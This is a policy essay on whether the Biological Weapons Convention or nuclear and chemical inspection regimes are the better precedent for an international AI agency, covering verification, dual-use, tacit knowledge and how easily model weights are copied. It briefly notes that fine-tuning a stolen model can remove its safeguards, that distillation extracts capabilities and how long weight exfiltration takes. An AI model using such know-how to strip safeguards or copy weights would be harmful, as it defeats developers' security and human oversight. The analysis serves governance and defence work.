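# Biotechnology and the Biological Weapons Convention as a Precedent for Governing AI

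## The Biological Weapons Convention and the idea of an international AI agency

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological and toxin weapons. It came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. It has no inspectors, and if one member suspects another of growing anthrax for its army, no international body has standing authority to carry out an inspection.

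People who want governments to control advanced AI jointly often propose an international agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to the comparison: AI is software, which outsiders struggle to see or count; private companies do most of the work; the technology has uses across the economy; and it changes faster than treaty bodies do. Much of this is also true of biotechnology, so some critics of the nuclear model think biology is the closer comparison. But biology is an awkward precedent for them, because nuclear and chemical weapons each have an inspectorate and biological weapons have none.

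Verification in arms control means gathering and judging evidence, through declarations, inspections or other monitoring, on whether a state is keeping an agreement. On 7 December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the Convention's members that the treaty gives them no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Governments can still watch one another with their own spies and satellites, but they lack a standing regime like the one Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes, with an agreed process for collecting, analysing and following up on information.

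### What the Convention requires

The treaty supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their production or storage. Article I closes that gap. As worded on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, members undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile ends.

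Article I bans biological agents according to their purpose instead of listing forbidden germs, so the treaty needs no amendment to cover a newly engineered pathogen. The drawback is that finding a pathogen proves very little, because biology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve peaceful or hostile purposes, often with the same organism. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, imagine inspectors who arrive at a high-security laboratory in Belarus and find scientists engineering a deadly strain of a tick-borne virus. The lead scientist says the team is working on a vaccine for Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. This may well be true, but the inspectors would have to judge what the scientists meant to do with the virus, and perhaps whether they had more of it than a vaccine project could need.

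Article II required members to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. Article III forbids handing such weapons to anyone, or helping any state or group to make them. Under Article IV, each member must take whatever measures its constitution requires to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. This provision is important because the treaty binds only states. The ban applies to companies and university laboratories through national law, and it may barely constrain them where a government has passed no adequate law.

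The treaty gives members two ways to address suspicions about one another. Article V commits them to consult and cooperate in solving any problem, either between two governments or in a wider meeting, but it does not oblige a suspected state to open a laboratory to inspection. Under Article VI, a member may take a complaint to the UN Security Council, and all members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Council has never started one. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, which built a vast secret weapons programme after joining the treaty, could have vetoed any investigation of it.

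The remaining obligations are about help. Article VII commits members to assist a state that a violation has put in danger, and Article X commits them to promote the peaceful uses of biology and to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development (United Nations, 2025). Article X can conflict with the rest of the treaty. A government that refuses to export a fermenter because it might be used in a weapons programme is arguably honouring Article III, but the country that wanted it for a vaccine factory can object under Article X.

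Nearly every country belongs to the convention. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025 as the 188th and 189th members, according to *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same total for December 2025. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190, which looks like a mistake. UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* has 185 members, but it predates the accessions of Comoros, Kiribati, Micronesia and Tuvalu, which bring the total to 189. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

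### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may do

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors visit routinely to check that the material is where it should be and that none has gone into a weapons programme. If the agency finds a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection. The early system concentrated on what states chose to declare, and secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed this weakness in the early 1990s. The agency responded in 1997 with a Model Additional Protocol, which widened its powers to investigate hidden sites in states that accept the protocol. Patrick and Barton report that 153 countries had signed the protocol and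 more than 700 facilities worldwide were under safeguards by 2021. If the agency's 35-member Board of Governors concludes that a state is in breach, it can refer the case to the Security Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done similar work since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Each of its 193 members must make "annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities" (OPCW secretariat, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Inspectors then make routine visits to declared sites, including commercial chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice challenge inspection, which the suspected state may not refuse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes voting rules that strongly favour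 the inspectors, since the 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. For a serious violation, the members can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or bring the matter to the Security Council.

Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can punish a determined government by itself. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons and failing to comply with its investigations, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and in 2024 Wasil and colleagues described the case as largely unresolved. Inspectors also don't always discover violations themselves. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, much as defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme. The more important difference is that IAEA inspectors then went to Iran and found it in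 breach of its obligations, and the agency reported this to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. No body had the authority to inspect a suspected biological programme and establish a breach in this way.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that verification is essential and that its absence undermined the Convention. The Iranian example supports a slightly narrower claim, that inspectors are most useful once somebody has told them where to look. Of the three treaties, the two with verification have much larger staffs. By Patrick and Barton's count in 2024, the IAEA employed about 2,500 people, the OPCW about 500, and the Convention's support unit four.

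### The proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2018, before today's chatbots existed, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposed an international agency that would draw up a common framework for regulating AI and inform national policies. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chesterman thought comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable, and wanted a short list of prohibitions instead. States would agree not to develop autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, or AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control. They would also ensure that every AI system in use could be traced to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and act as a contact point in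 emergencies, as the IAEA came to do for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl.

The IAEA appealed to Chesterman partly because of the bargain behind it. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear technology for power and medicine if they gave up seeking a bomb, and the agency grew out of that offer. An AI agency might likewise offer states that lag in AI a share of the technology's benefits if they accept limits. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise, but the convention has no inspectors, so a bargain over peaceful uses is evidently not enough to produce them.

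Chesterman also cites the Convention directly, answering doubts that states would ever renounce a useful weapon by pointing out that they have already renounced chemical and biological ones. This is fair evidence that states will sign a ban, but weaker evidence that they will create an agency, since they signed the Biological Weapons Convention without creating one. Governments in 1972 accepted a ban they could not verify partly because they saw little military value in biological weapons, and it is far from clear that governments today see as little in AI.

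The proposal reached a much wider public on 22 May 2023, when three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant future systems dramatically more capable than even an AI with general human-level ability. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set how securely developers had to guard them. Projects well below the threshold would not need licences or audits. They suggested that companies might begin by adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and that individual countries might impose them before any international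 body did.

They proposed to set the threshold by a system's capability or by resources such as compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Training a leading model takes many of these chips and a lot of electricity, and they thought that tracking both could make the scheme workable. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. An inspector of AI could therefore be looking for either a large building full of hardware or a file on a disk.

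The threshold in OpenAI's version of the agency resembles nuclear safeguards, because it gives inspectors a quantity to measure before they need to ask about intent. Chesterman's version, which would ban turning AI into weapons, is closer to Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. The software that steers a delivery drone may need little change to steer an armed one, so an inspector who read the code could be in much the same position as the imaginary visitors to the Belarusian laboratory. A measurable threshold avoids that problem only if the quantity it measures corresponds to the danger. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less compute, an agency that counted chips accurately could still miss those systems.

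Within weeks of the OpenAI post, Guterres backed the idea of an AI watchdog like the IAEA, as OODA Loop reported. Academic interest followed, though Hatz found that most analyses of the IAEA model also emphasize its limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement. Some advocates have since made more modest proposals. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but would not license every model.

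The OpenAI post cites nuclear energy and synthetic biology as historical examples of technologies whose risks were too grave to deal with only after the harm was done. It models its proposed international agency on the one for nuclear energy.

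## The case that AI is closer to biotechnology than to nuclear technology

Critics attacked that choice of model within weeks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear technology and AI are too different in type for nuclear governance to guide the governance of AI.

People who favour the nuclear comparison are mostly thinking of the scale of the danger. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", because failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible. The biotechnology comparison is about how people make a technology, who has it and how it spreads. So a person could think AI is as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb and still doubt that there would be much for inspectors to examine.

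Critics tend to raise their objections piecemeal, but together the objections make an argument with four premises:

1. AI consists mainly of knowledge and not of scarce materials.
2. Many organisations in many countries already have it.
3. Private companies do most of the development.
4. The same systems serve peaceful and hostile ends, at every stage of development.

Biotechnology fits this description much better than nuclear technology does, so anyone designing an AI agency should study the Biological Weapons Convention before the IAEA. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) comes closest to making the whole argument. All four premises need some qualification, especially the one about knowledge.

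### Knowledge and materials

The premise is that someone who has learned how to make the technology does not then need a rare material to make it. This is a stronger claim than saying the technology involves knowledge, which is true of every technology.

Nuclear weapons fail this test, as governments learned when they tried to control the knowledge behind them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission before the United States had a bomb project. Soviet physicists noticed that such papers had become scarce in the *Physical Review* and took this as confirmation that a bomb was a serious possibility. After the war, American law made categories of nuclear information secret by default, but the Soviet Union still built fission and fusion bombs within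 a few years, with help from its spies. Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) observes that efforts against proliferation ended up concentrating on physical things governments could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

Biology offers less to monitor than nuclear technology does. A laboratory with a few bacterial cells can grow as many as it likes. A finished AI model is even less tangible, since it consists of weights and some code. Vermeer's history of encryption suggests that attempts to contain such products can go badly. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer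 advises policymakers to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

One objection is that neither biology nor AI consists of knowledge alone. Genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things such as cell cultures or human subjects, as Vermeer notes, and strict laws govern work on them. Genetic engineering also takes tacit knowledge, the practised skill that nobody can fully write down. AI developers need specialised chips, and Klyman and Piliero admit that AI resembles nuclear technology in this respect. An advanced model requires enough of these chips, just as a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium.

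*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues that chips are a poor analogue for uranium. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Controls on chips can therefore be evaded, but controls on nuclear technology were evaded too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and few people concluded from this that safeguards were pointless.

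AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways and biotechnology in others. Training an advanced model requires a scarce physical input, as building a nuclear bomb does but growing bacteria does not. After training, though, the model's weights are easier to share than a pathogen. A thief with enough computers can use a copied model as well as its developer can, while someone who steals a virus still needs someone competent to grow it.

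### How far each technology has spread

President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Dozens of other countries could have built a bomb but did not.

Biotechnology spread more easily than nuclear technology. The Manhattan Project made its fissile material at remote sites in Tennessee and Washington state, but by the 1970s biologists could splice DNA on a laboratory bench in a city. Issues in Science and Technology describes how a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976 to write rules for experiments at Harvard and MIT. Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places wrote their own rules. Few city councils have had to do the same for plutonium production.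 Access to biotechnology has widened since then, and INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warned in December 2025 that the Convention deals poorly with people who don't work for a government.

AI development already spanned "tens of firms and countries" in 2024, according to Klyman and Piliero, and anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best. This is still roughly true in December 2026. The best downloadable ("open-weight") models trail the leading ones by some months.

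But the most advanced work is far more concentrated. A handful of companies build the leading models, and Klyman and Piliero themselves put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds. They think this lets the two governments decide between them what controls to place on advanced systems. No two governments have ever had that much control over molecular biology. The situation is closer to the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the nuclear weapons.

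Horowitz and Kahn reply that the lead is temporary and only partial. If models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, most criminals and the main military uses, then a regime that controls the leaders will miss most of what matters. This is a good point about ordinary uses, but whether it holds for catastrophic ones depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes only from whichever systems are the most powerful at the time, an agency will always have a short list of developers to watch. If it comes from a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, the list will grow as that ability gets cheaper to develop. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* calls the speed of diffusion the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, and on the second assumption it is probably right. Nuclear weapons have spread to ten countries in eight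 decades, which is slow enough for treaty negotiators to keep up.

### Private development

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissile material and the related technical information. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to bring companies into nuclear power. Biotechnology, by contrast, developed in universities and then in companies founded by academics. Governments play an even smaller part in developing AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies worldwide produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

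Private development complicates any treaty because, as with the Convention, a government's promise binds companies only through national law. In 2004, the UN Security Council tried to address this problem for weapons of mass destruction through Resolution 1540, which required every state to adopt domestic controls against their spread to non-state groups. INSS describes the resolution as only a partial solution because it commits states to building their own legal and regulatory capacity, and not all have done so.

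Private ownership hasn't kept inspectors out of the chemical industry, however. The OPCW routinely visits commercial plants, and an AI agency that covered only the largest developers would have far fewer sites to visit. Defenders of the biological comparison can answer that an AI company has more to lose from a visit, because what is being inspected may be its most valuable secret. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often check for a banned substance without learning the firm's most valuable secrets. Companies also have a commercial reason to work around the rules, and Klyman and Piliero accuse the chip designer Nvidia of doing so repeatedly with American export controls. These problems of cost and confidentiality would make an AI agency slower and more expensive to set up, but the OPCW had to solve versions of them too.

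### Peaceful and hostile uses

Klyman and Piliero say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States relies on this line in its cooperation arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no comparable line. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes marketing emails can write disinformation just as fluently.

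Proponents of this view overstate how separate civilian and military nuclear technology are. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is why Iran's enrichment programme caused such alarm. But nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a stock of uranium is, and so judge how close it is to being usable in a weapon. Inspectors have no comparable measure for a virus or a trained AI model.

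Vermeer, oddly, lists genetic engineering as not dual-use. His table describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). He leaves biological weapons out of the comparison because a separate international prohibition covers them. His biological precedent is therefore biologists' effort to prevent accidents, and his report does not supply a precedent for a weapons treaty.

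A more serious objection is that AI has a far wider range of uses than biology. Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, points out that pathogens attack living bodies, which have evolved defences and which medicine understands better every year. AI could do damage through computer networks, infrastructure, courts, elections or financial markets, few of which were built to withstand it. When a reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, Manheim answered that those hosts are fairly static targets too. Horowitz and Kahn also stress AI's breadth, saying that it isn't a weapon at all and that its most common uses will be commercial.

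AI's breadth of uses makes inspection harder than it is in biology, because almost any AI system has a plausible peaceful explanation. To that extent it supports the argument, but it also makes the Convention harder to copy. Governments could renounce biological weapons because a country can give up weaponised anthrax and keep its pharmaceutical industry. It is much less clear what a country would give up by renouncing "AI weapons", or whether its army would agree to do without them.

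### The models that critics prefer

Critics who accept most of these premises still disagree about which governance measures to adopt. Klyman and Piliero want governments to focus on conduct, because they can limit it even where a technology has spread too far to contain. They propose that the United States and China promise to limit their use of AI in influence operations, much as Presidents Obama and Xi promised in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They also suggest that countries notify one another before large training runs, an idea taken from a Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres.

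They name the Biological Weapons Convention as a model that "may be feasible" for AI, but they give it only a sentence. In that sentence they recommend sorting laboratories into tiers of concern and giving one agency the power to authorise them and another the power to shut them down. Even the best-known endorsement of the treaty as a model for AI is therefore mostly an endorsement of arrangements that the treaty does not contain, and that sound more like the safety rules countries impose on their own laboratories.

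Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model on partly different grounds. They call the non-proliferation regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. They also argue that the strategic value of a nuclear weapon is all or nothing, since a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, though they allow that superintelligence might change this. They recommend the US Food and Drug Administration, the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications, and the Law of the Sea as models, rather than biological weapons governance. The powers of these models vary widely. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the American market, while the telecommunications union mainly coordinates standards and radio frequencies. A government could follow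 their advice and end up with either kind of body.

Vermeer argues that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires substantial resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks something like the IAEA could work. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he recommends looking to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific institutions helped researchers turn their shared concerns into guidelines. In that case, he suggests, an international body might resemble the World Health Organization. He would move from the nuclear approach to the biological one once people can easily create dangerous models on general-purpose computers, because controlling specialised hardware may then stop working.

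Vermeer would recommend the biological model for AI in some circumstances. That model succeeded because the early genetic engineers were a small community who broadly agreed that their work carried real risks, and he finds no such agreement in AI today. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the field ignored it, including many of the people who had signed.

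Hatz reports that a 2017 study by Allen and Chan examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They drew goals from all four cases, such as keeping the American lead, supporting peaceful use and reducing the risk of catastrophe. Those goals can conflict, as they did over encryption, but they don't depend on AI resembling any one of the four technologies.

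### What an analogy is for

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a new kind of electricity. Maas argues that an analogy can be more or less suited to a purpose, but not wrong. He also warns that a proposal to copy an institution contains an implicit analogy. Calling for an IAEA for AI, for example, suggests without argument that AI presents the sort of problem the IAEA can handle.

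The comments on Manheim's post contain much the same disagreement. Manheim had written that the differences between biological and AI risk were "much more compelling" than the similarities. One commenter replied that whether two things are more alike than different depends on what somebody wants to infer, since two people may have nearly identical hearts but quite different taste in films. Manheim accepted that careful comparisons can be useful, but said that in practice people were making careless ones, such as the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

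Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons shows what careful use of them might look like. Many of the 43 works take concepts or warnings from nuclear history instead of using it as a template. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter one another from racing to superintelligence. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that freezes one country's lead in AI is likely to fail for the same reason. Even a failed plan can widen the range of ideas politicians are willing to discuss. Hatz's central finding is that none of these uses requires close similarity, and that for warnings, the differences between two technologies can be the lesson.

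The Biological Weapons Convention has mostly served as a warning. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes it as a case study of a treaty that relied too much on states reporting on themselves and so failed to detect the Soviet programme. People who want enforceable limits on AI still look to other treaties for a template. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) picks the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents because they have inspectors. Inspection is a reasonable basis for choosing a design, but it doesn't show that governments would agree to that design for AI.

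### Whether a closer match predicts better

The four premises are meant to support the prediction that an AI agency would meet the same fate as biological verification. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested how well experts predict from analogies by asking them to forecast the decisions that people made in eight real conflicts. Experts working unaided were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

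This result modestly supports using analogies, but gives less support for searching for the single best one. The experiment compared a procedure with unaided judgement, not close analogies with distant ones. The experts who reached 60% may also simply have been better informed. Still, the result gives some reason to consult several treaties, especially since the history of each is a single case. Hatz notes that historians cannot rerun events to see which features mattered.

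The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful treaty to add to the comparison. Chemistry is dual-use, chemical companies are mostly private, and the industry has spread around the world, yet chemical weapons have an inspectorate with strong powers on paper. Those three properties alone can't explain why biological weapons have none. The remaining premise is knowledge, or more exactly the lack of a material that states can declare and inspectors can measure. AI resembles biology least consistently on this premise. It may not explain the missing inspectorate either, because comparing the technologies alone can't show how much the low military value of germs mattered in 1972.

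## Copyable model weights and the hands-on skill that biology demands

Even when a biologist publishes a method in full, other laboratories may be unable to get it to work, because much experimental skill is tacit knowledge that people gain by practice and by working with others. Biology has no scarce material like plutonium, but the need for this skill is still a barrier. The barrier is much lower for a trained AI model, because most of its ability is in a file that can be copied. This is probably the largest difference between the two technologies, though AI may be narrowing it by giving expert advice to beginners in biology.

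### Knowledge that instructions leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He had earlier used the example of riding a bicycle, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

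The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear bombs in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed people who had designed bombs at the American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on computer simulations but had to judge when to believe them, and they had learned to do so from older colleagues and from test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing and testing bombs for long enough, the skill would be lost as the designers died, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work even with all the documents.

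The early spread of the bomb gives this argument some support. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet Union did not test a copy until 1949. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years however skilled their designers were. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. They never had to build it, so the exercise tested only design, the part of the job where written knowledge helps most.

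### Weapons programmes that had the documents

Microbes make the problem worse because they mutate and react to small differences in handling, so a procedure that works in one building can fail in another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that such failures repeatedly delayed well-funded programmes.

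Her Soviet example is the secret programme that Moscow ran in violation of the Convention. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. The government then moved production to a new site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant received the written procedures, but its staff could not reproduce the product from them. They needed several more years of work, and help from specialists who had come from the older sites, to do what Sverdlovsk had done. These scientists worked in the same country for the same programme, with full official support. A foreign government or a terrorist group that stole the same documents would have had none of those advantages.

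Iraq started its biological weapons programme in earnest in the mid-1980s. It bought equipment abroad and could read the published science, and the scientist who led much of the work had a British doctorate. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but the weapons were crude and would have spread the agents poorly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on management. Secrecy kept teams from learning from one another, and frightened subordinates had little reason to report failures. Iraq also had only about five years, so we can't tell from its record how far it would have got with more time.

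The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a terrorist group that sought biological weapons. It had great wealth, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, and in the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents. No one is known to have died in these attempts. The cult then turned to chemistry and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and attributed much of the biological failure to a lack of hands-on skill. But the anthrax that the cult sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, which no amount of skill would have turned into a weapon.

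Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades working with anthrax at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, one of the few people who already had the necessary skill succeeded alone where a rich organisation had failed.

Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines legitimate scientific work, including an experiment at Stony Brook University in New York. In 2002 researchers there announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that anyone with the sequence could soon do the same. Vogel found that the work depended on techniques learned at the bench, and that following the laboratory's written protocol did not reliably give good results. Like a model's weights, a virus's sequence is a file that anyone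 can email. But turning the sequence into a virus takes a laboratory, skilled people, and DNA, whose suppliers can screen their orders.

None of these cases is a clean test, because all the weapons programmes were secret, much of the Soviet evidence consists of participants' memories, and each failure had more than one cause. Together they still make it hard to believe that documents and money are enough, though it remains plausible that a determined government can succeed. In the introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a count of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, of which 23 had a programme or probably did. They expect controls on materials or knowledge to have trouble stopping well-funded states, and would rather reduce states' desire for the weapons. The need for tacit knowledge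 is a much better defence against amateurs than against such states.

### Copying a trained model

Training records a practised skill in a file, which Polanyi's cyclist can't do with the skill of riding. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's weights capture what it has learned. The engineers who trained the model can't restate most of that learning as rules, so in a sense it is tacit too. But a computer can copy it perfectly, and nobody has been able to copy a microbiologist's hands-on skill that way.

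The copying takes hours. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers among its weights), stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. There are eight bits in a byte, and a 1-gigabit line carries a billion bits a second:

- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 8 bits = 8,000,000,000,000 bits
- 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

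Real models can be larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, copying it over the same line would take a little over six hours. A developer can slow copying by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At a hundredth of the line's speed, the trillion-parameter model would take about nine days to copy, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

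Someone who has the file still needs hardware to run it. The weights have to fit into the memory of AI chips. Leading chips each hold very roughly 100 to 300 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs about four to ten of them, plus memory for the text it is working on. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that running an open-weight model locally can demand substantial computing resources and expertise, but that companies will run such models for customers cheaply, so users of a public release needn't own any chips. A thief would probably need to own the machines or rent them without attracting attention.

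This requirement also weakens with time. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. So a government that relied on hardware to keep a particular ability from most people would have to expect that ability to reach home computers fairly soon.

Copying a model's weights doesn't give someone the skill to train its successor. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce a model from its weights alone, because developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Training a leading model also takes many judgements about data and methods, which a team learns to make by training earlier models. This is tacit knowledge, much like the hands-on skill that biology demands. A stolen model therefore goes out of date as its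 developer moves on. But whoever steals it can adapt it cheaply by training it a little further on material of their choosing, which is often enough to remove its safeguards. Copied models might also supply some of the missing skill if they became able to do AI research themselves, a prospect that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about.

Others can copy a model's abilities even without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. They don't need access to the developer's internal systems, and the developer may not know it is happening. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, said that Chinese companies were systematically distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

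No one can reliably take back a model's weights once they are public. Meta learned this in 2023, when the weights of its first Llama model began to spread beyond the intended researchers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that Meta tried to have the copies taken down, then released Llama 2 openly a few months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that hosting sites can remove a model, which deters many casual users. But copies on private machines survive, and the developer can't make anyone install a fix if a dangerous flaw is discovered.

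### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The size of this problem depends on how good the freely available models are. The latest figure, which Epoch AI published on 16 October 2026, is for cyber-security. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged in general ability by four months on average since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

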